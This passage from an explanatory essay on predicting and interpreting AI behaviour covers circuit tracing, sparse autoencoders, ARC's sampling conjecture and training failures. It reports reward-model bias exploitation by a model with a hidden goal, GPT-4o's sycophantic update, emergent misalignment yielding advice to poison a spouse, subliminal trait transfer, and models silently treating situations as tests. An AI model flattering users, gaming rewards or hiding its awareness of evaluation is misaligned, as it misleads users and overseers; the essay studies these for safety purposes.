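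This helps anyone who wants to forecast an average from a few runs. It is less informative about emergent abilities. All of these models did no better than guessing on the harder tests, so the study could not show whether seeds matter more when an ability is about to appear.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two separate groups. Some networks had learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, while others mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually.

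Suppose a successful run scores 90, a failed run scores 5, and a researcher can afford only one run of each size. If the smaller run fails and the larger one succeeds, the result can look like a jump with scale.

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average over many runs | The researcher's single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| Second | 40% | 39 | 5 |
| Third | 60% | 56 | 90 |
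| Largest | 80% | 73 | 90 |

The researcher would report an ability that appears suddenly in the third model. If repeated, the same experiment could by chance show it in the smallest model or not at all.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in a language model with 500 million weights. They replaced the weights in some of its final parts with random numbers and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required form. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while the others did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10%.

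The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, so the accuracy metric hadn't created them. But the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster, so a scaling law could have predicted every copy's loss correctly without identifying which copies would learn to answer the questions.

These were small or partly rebuilt models, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see whether the pattern holds. If it does, the best possible forecast for some abilities is a probability. A company that trains its largest model only once will get a model that either has the ability or lacks it, and a 10% chance of a dangerous ability would be hard to act on. But the pattern could also provide a warning, because a few networks in the addition experiment succeeded at sizes where most still failed. A developer who trained many cheap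 models with different seeds might therefore see a rare success well before the ability became common.

### Signs inside the model

Some researchers hope to get an earlier warning by looking inside a model while it trains. If the circuit behind an ability forms before the ability shows up in tests, a developer who found the circuit would have time to act. The circuit did form first in the network that learned to add, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), gives examples from language models. In one, the circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge seemed to have stopped improving, and rapid improvement followed. In another, parts of a model that track the grammatical links between words appeared before its accuracy on a grammar test rose.

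Barez and colleagues stress that researchers found nearly all such signs in hindsight. The researchers studied the finished model, which already had the ability, and so knew what to look for in saved copies from earlier in the run. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of a more mathematical approach, which estimates how complex a model's solution is from how its loss responds to small changes in the weights. These estimates change at about the same time as known events in training, but nobody has yet used them to predict such an event.

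Biderman and colleagues give a good example of predicting something before observing it. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. By contrast, they write, AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict beforehand what a model will do.

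One exception is whether a model will memorise a particular passage, such as somebody's private details. Researchers have forecast this from smaller models and from the early part of the same training run, and the early part gives better forecasts. Barez and colleagues explain that a missed warning is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a missed warning means paying for a full model that then leaks the passage. The same reasoning would apply to most dangerous abilities.

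Another exception is reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in training without giving the answers that people want. Given one case that will lead to reward hacking and one that won't, a predictor that uses measurements from earlier in training ranks them correctly about 82% of the time. That is useful for deciding which runs to examine closely, but far too uncertain to justify releasing a model without testing it. For the broader abilities that worry safety researchers, Barez and colleagues call prospective forecasting "underdeveloped", and they want early-warning signs to pass tests of this kind before anyone relies on them.

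## Whether a trained model's behaviour can be explained from its weights

Once a model is trained, its developer can read its weights and no longer has to forecast them. But Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

How hard it is to explain a model's behaviour from its weights depends on what needs explaining. An engineer may want to know why the model gave one particular answer, which involves a single input. She may want to explain a type of behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users, which covers many inputs. Or she may want to show that a harmful behaviour is absent, which is a claim about every input the system will receive. Safety depends on showing that harmful behaviour is absent, but researchers have made most of their progress on explaining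 single answers.

### From units to features

The obvious place to start is with the individual units, but most units in a large language model respond to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share. Suppose that a layer has two units and represents three concepts:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
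| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 is involved in all three concepts, so nobody could say what it stands for on its own. But each concept has its own pattern across the two units. To measure how strongly a concept is present, one multiplies each unit's activity by its number in that concept's row, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If the activity is (1, 0), the totals for Texas, rhyme and law are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly leaves only Texas.

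This works well when few concepts are present at once. If Texas and rhyme occur together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives each of them only half its true strength.

In a real model, researchers don't know the patterns in advance. They train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It converts a layer's activity, a, into a long list of feature strengths, f, and then uses f to build a copy of the activity, â. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

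|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading passages in which it is active.

A transcoder is similar, but it takes a layer's input and predicts its output. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets researchers follow a calculation from one feature to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method and applies it to an 18-layer language model.

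### Tracing one answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text.

To find out, the team built a replacement model for this prompt by running the prompt and noting which features were active. The transcoder never reproduces the original activity exactly, so they added the differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. Holding these parts fixed let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

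The result is a graph of features and the links between them. The team removed the weaker links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test whether the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked the same way. After settling on the labels and groups, they altered the activity inside Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

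In the most convincing test, the team identified a set of California features using a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. Some of the other tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the method guarantees certain effects inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

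Some Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so both of the original hypotheses were partly right. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel in almost every prompt they studied.

This explains one answer and supports predictions about what will happen if somebody changes a part. But it was not a shortcut to the answer, because the team had to run the model to find the active features. A new prompt also requires a new graph, because the error nodes and attention patterns change. Tracing an answer this way takes far more work than running the model to get it.

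Most attempts also fail. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error nodes are one gap. Attention is another, because the graph takes as given which words the model draws on and doesn't explain why. If a model refused a request mainly because of which words it attended to, the graph could leave out the most important step.

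### Explaining a type of behaviour

An explanation is more useful when the same features account for many answers. One of the team's best examples is a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had trained it on texts describing supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit other biases described in the texts, which it had not been trained to exploit.

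Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about these biases. It was also active in all 100 short exchanges formatted as conversations with an assistant, whatever their subject. When the team kept the questions but removed the conversation format, it was active in only one. They found several similar features and suppressed the whole group.

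| Request | Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | adds a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Name some top law schools | advises calling the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | encourages the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

One group of features therefore helped cause several odd behaviours that looked largely unrelated. A tester who saw only the answers might have treated the behaviours as separate faults.

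But the bias features did not explain everything. When the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate", mostly because of features for herbs and other ordinary parts of cooking. Training had apparently linked recipes directly to chocolate, as well as creating the general tendency to exploit biases. Suppressing the bias features still changed this answer to "vegetables". In another recipe, though, the direct link might have been strong enough by itself, so removing only the bias features might not have solved the problem.

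Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic interpretability can create false confidence when the understanding it gives is partial or incorrect, and that safety guarantees built on it "may fail unexpectedly". The soup example shows how this could happen even when the partial explanation is correct.

When researchers don't find a mechanism, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacks it or their method missed it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes were often active before the second line began. For example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active after a line ending in "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may not have features for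 some of the planned words. Similarly, if a search for features related to deception found nothing, the model may have no mechanism for deception, or the transcoder may not have features for it.

The features also depend partly on chance. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights learned different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes, along with features that are never active, duplicate features, and single concepts that split into several features. A list of features is therefore not a complete inventory of what the model represents. This doesn't undermine the Sacramento result, because the researchers changed the model and saw the answer change, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude from the list that something is absent.

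An explanation may not carry over to the next model either. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits examine one model, and often just one saved copy of it. Researchers usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in a larger version or after training with a different seed. Biderman and colleagues describe one study, by Tigges and colleagues, that compared saved copies and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent. Similarly, all five small adding networks used the same algorithm, but at different frequencies. A company could hope to reuse the outline of an explanation, but it would have to check the details again each time it updated its model.

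### Less ambitious explanations

Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the adding network did its sums, leads the team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should measure their progress on practical tasks. His example was an Anthropic project that dealt with a model's tendency to recognise when it was being tested. Adding a simple pattern to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

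Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. One reason is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers therefore have more need to examine the activity inside the model.

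Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a piece of the model's activity in ordinary text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much produces a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. The team supported the finding with other methods.

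That support was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could score well by using words in a way that works between them but misleads a human reader. But the descriptions were useful in a stricter test than the study of chocolate recipes, where the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. In the stricter test, AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

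Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages how small changes in the activity affect later parts of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor results. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

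These tools are better suited to monitoring than to the derivation in the original argument. They read the activity that an input produces, so somebody has to run the model on that input first. They could catch a harmful plan while the model is carrying it out, which would be valuable, but they do not show what the model will do with an untried input.

OpenAI has tried to make the models themselves easier to read by training small language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Its researchers could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in code. Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size less capable, and so far the approach has worked only for models far smaller than commercial ones. It is promising mainly because the models are designed to be readable,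 whereas a transcoder has to recover what ordinary training has mixed together.

The change of direction at Anthropic and Google DeepMind shows that people who know the work well don't expect complete explanations soon enough to rely on them. Such explanations may still be possible, but for a company deciding whether to release a model this year, it matters more that they aren't expected in time.

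### Whether an explanation can cost less than running the model

Explaining a single answer can hardly take less work than running the model once, but explaining why a claim holds for many inputs can easily take less work than running the model on all of them. For example, someone who understands the trigonometry the adding network uses can be fairly sure of its answers without trying every sum. The hope for safety is that a large model's behaviour can also be explained for huge numbers of inputs together.

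The theory of computation shows that no method is likely to find such explanations quickly for every network. Consider a tiny network whose inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and suppose that an output of 1 would be harmful. Its units apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

u₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b)

u₂ = ReLU(a − b)

u₃ = ReLU(b)

output = ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃)

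The output can be 1 only if all three units are at 0.

| a | b | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit blocks the harmful output for some rows of the table, and together they block it for all four. With 300 inputs, the table would have about 2 × 10^90 rows. Deciding whether a large collection of such units blocks the output for every row is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A method that could quickly verify any neural network would also solve satisfiability quickly, because a network of this kind can represent any satisfiability problem, with one unit for each condition.

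Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour can be just as hard. An empty network outputs 0, so if the network above never produces a 1, deleting every unit leaves its behaviour unchanged. The smallest circuit that matches the network on all inputs is therefore empty exactly when the harmful output never occurs. A fast method that always found the smallest circuit could also be used to solve satisfiability puzzles quickly.

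These results have the same weakness as the arguments from the halting problem: they apply only to methods that must work in every case. Engineers routinely solve very large practical satisfiability problems because those problems have structure that a program can exploit. A trained model may have helpful structure too. Researchers who trace circuits also don't require the smallest possible circuit or a perfect match.

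### The matching sampling principle

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that a short text could capture what a large model does. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, agrees that people may never fully understand such a model, but it conjectures that a computer program could use an explanation as long and unreadable as the model itself. The explanation would help the program estimate an average, such as how often the model causes a catastrophe.

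The usual way to estimate an average is by sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which understanding a model would be much cheaper. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

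10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find this out. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden cause can bring about all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An incomplete explanation could therefore lead to a very precise estimate that is badly wrong.

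The conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input has two parts, c and x, both strings of random bits. For a given c, let m(c) be the average output over all x, and let V(c) be the variance, a measure of how much the output varies with x. The principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

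1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² times as long as running M once.
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of V(c).
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions are based on what sampling can do. If we average the model's outputs on 1/ε² random values of x, the expected squared error is the variance divided by the number of runs, or ε² × V(c). With ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as averaging them would be. The input includes a part c because, if the estimator had to find only one average, the explanation could simply contain it.

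The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must derive the average from the network's structure, without relying on the tested inputs being typical. Suppose a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would count only those hundred cases, giving an average of 100/2^n for n-bit inputs. If the output really is always 1, the Center believes there must be a short explanation, which the estimator may use.

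This strictness is meant for models that behave well in tests and badly later. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) extends the rule to every part of the model, so that no estimate relies on even a single unit's past behaviour being typical. Winer wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without ever having seen it cause one. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on the subject, suggests that the principle could even define mechanistic interpretability. An explanation would then be good enough if a program could use it to do at least as well as sampling, even if no person could follow it.

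### Results for networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is for wide networks with random weights. A single unit shows why sampling can be wasteful. Suppose it receives two independent numbers from the standard bell curve, multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and applies ReLU. The sum also follows the standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 random runs.

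In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to whole networks. Their method starts with a description of the inputs and uses the weights to work out how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The description contains the average activity of each unit, how the units vary together and, for greater accuracy, relationships among three or more units.

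The team proved that, when high accuracy is needed, their best method can be about n times faster than sampling for a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers. The proof covers only certain kinds of unit, but the method also worked in experiments with the more common ReLU units. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of about ten million, and was sometimes more than a hundred times better. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which is encouraging for safety, because rare events are the hardest to find by sampling.

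The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of units per layer, and K sets how complicated a relationship the method tracks. With n = 256 and K = 3, (L/n)^K is about 0.000004 for four layers and 0.06 for a hundred.

A larger limitation is that a network with random weights has not learned anything. Whatever makes a chatbot dangerous comes from training, which creates relationships among the weights that a method for random networks doesn't account for. By the end of 2025, the Center had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but Wu and colleagues still list trained networks in general as an open problem.

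### What the conjecture would show about weak emergence

If the matching sampling principle is true, people can in principle deduce a model's averages without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. That would contradict Worden's claim that the only theory of a large network is the list of its weights. But people might still need to simulate the model, because the time limit allows the estimator to run it many times.

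The Center gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only ten affect the output. By chance, the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An explanation can identify the ten bits, which reduces the number of inputs to check from 2^100 to 1,024. The estimator still has to run the circuit on those 1,024, because there is no deeper reason for the figure of 49%. That figure may therefore still be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although the explanation has greatly reduced the simulation needed.

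The principle also doesn't make single answers easier to derive. If c is the whole input and x is empty, the output can't vary, so V(c) is zero and the estimator has to be exactly right, which it can be by running the model once. Every individual answer could therefore be computationally irreducible even if the principle held for every network.

The stronger results, in which an estimator does much better than sampling, matter more to the dispute about weak emergence. One can estimate the average output of a wide random network with good accuracy without running the network, so at that accuracy the average is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. The Center expects similar reductions in computation for trained networks because they have so much structure, but this hope goes beyond the principle itself.

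If the principle is false, there is some network whose average output people can estimate by sampling but cannot deduce with a similar amount of computation. A slower deduction might still exist, so the average would not necessarily be weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, but in practice engineers would have to learn it by testing. One such network wouldn't show that the same is true of chatbots, which might be nothing like it. Wu and colleagues suggest testing the principle on cellular automata, which are close to Bedau's own examples. Nobody can strictly prove or refute the principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

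If the principle holds, an explanation exists, but an engineer still needs to find it. The Center proposes a stronger version, in which a second program monitors the training run and builds the explanation as the model learns, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which the Center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. Winer would then train the model further to reduce the estimated rate of catastrophes.

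Such a plan could provide the kind of claim that safety requires, since it would cover all inputs together and wouldn't depend on someone having found a harmful one. It would estimate that harm is rare, but wouldn't prove it impossible. Winer lists two things the plan needs besides an estimator for trained models. One is a way to handle the inputs people really type, which, unlike random bits, nobody can describe with a formula. The other is a mathematically precise measure of how good or bad an output is, which the estimator needs in order to count any output as a catastrophe.

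## What goes wrong when engineers cannot trace a behaviour to its training

Even a complete explanation of how a model produces a behaviour would not explain why training produced that mechanism. To keep the behaviour out of the next model, engineers have to trace it back to something in the training rules, such as a reward or a set of examples. This is easier than the derivation in the original argument because it starts from a behaviour that somebody has already seen, but developers still often fail to find the cause in time.

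### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a behaviour to its training. In November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming.

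The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. An average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as an average answer without that personality:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

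This pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

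That left the goblins in ordinary answers unexplained. The team followed the model through training and found that as creature words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit had spread beyond the setting in which the reward applied. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training. Once the reward had made goblins more common, more of them could end up in those examples, and a model that learned from the examples would use the word more readily still. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

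OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. The company resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

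A more dangerous behaviour might be much harder to trace. A computer can count an unusual word like "goblin", but a tendency to give slightly worse advice to some users would leave no such word to search for. The team also had the answers and scores from training, which people outside the company do not have, and it still took about four months to get from the first check to the retirement of the personality. The conclusion is still an inference, though a good one. OpenAI's account does not mention training a second model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test.

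### The update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem, whose cause it never identified as precisely. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. No test before release measured sycophancy, although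 staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery, because people often enjoy it. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that learned to flatter could have scored well in both training and the trial.

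OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, Willison (2025) wrote that he had found the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail in the second. According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

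As a simplified example, suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while two new rewards are each 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one.

| Rewards in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main reward 70%, one new reward 30% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Main reward 40%, two new rewards 30% each | 0.58 | 0.72 |

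Adding either new reward alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead. An engineer looking for a single change that caused the problem would not find one.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It could stop the harm without a firmer diagnosis because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o, and switching everyone back took about a day. Rolling back works only if the developer notices the fault quickly and has an earlier model without it.

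### Insecure code and unrelated malice

In both cases, the link between training and behaviour looks reasonable in hindsight. Some experiments have produced links that are much harder to foresee. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI found one by accident.

Researchers studying how accurately language models can describe themselves fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When asked to rate its own alignment (how well it fits human values), the fine-tuned model gave a score of 40 out of 100. The researchers then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. It responded that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband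 to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The team named this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions because the answers were interesting, so 5.9% is probably the fairer estimate.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) describes several comparison models that help to narrow down the cause.

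| Examples used for fine-tuning | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | sometimes malicious |
| Secure code | almost never malicious |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a good reason | almost never malicious |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | malicious only when the trigger is present |

The third row suggests that the malice depends on the assistant harming someone who trusts it, not on insecure code alone. The team also compared the model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Unlike that model, the insecure-code model still refused most such requests.

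Before publishing, the team tested whether experts could have predicted the results. They gave researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Evans, who is quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent Misalignment AI trained to write insecure code also became a misanthropic Nazi* (2025). Including invented results was a sensible precaution, since people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it.

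Evans later offered a tentative explanation. A helpful assistant rarely sabotages its users' code, but a malicious one often would. Suppose that the model behaves like a malicious character with probability m, that this character writes insecure code half the time, and that the helpful character does so 1% of the time. The chance of insecure code is then

0.5 × m + 0.01 × (1 − m)

The chance is about 1.5% if m is 1%, and about 11% if m is 20%. Training rewards insecure code, so it can raise m. The model could instead learn to be malicious only when writing code, but none of the examples shows it being helpful elsewhere, so nothing in the training discourages general malice.

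### Persona features

Researchers at OpenAI then found evidence for something like this inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, money and other subjects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggests that a user who needs money quickly rob a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the thousand features whose activity had increased most on their test questions and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect was active in ordinary text mainly where morally dubious characters were speaking, so they called it the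 "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

The toxic persona feature could warn of misalignment before the usual tests detected it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, their tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

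But the team found this feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they searched without the test questions, it was still among the hundred features that increased most, but someone would have had to pick it out. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because the bad behaviour was common and they knew what to look for. The toxic persona is also only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening other features, which fine-tuning had weakened, could re-align misaligned models.

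Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies with the model, the random seed and how long training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tried 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds, and another three did so with one. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task, so stopping early often avoided it. Evans had seen a gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models very early in training, so the timing may depend on the model or the test. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data.

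This makes emergent misalignment less of a threat in any one training run, but no easier to foresee. An engineer would have had to guess that model size, seed and answer length all mattered. Better forecasts may be possible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

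### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader of the insecure code could at least see that something was wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data can look entirely harmless.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on these, without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says it loves cats.

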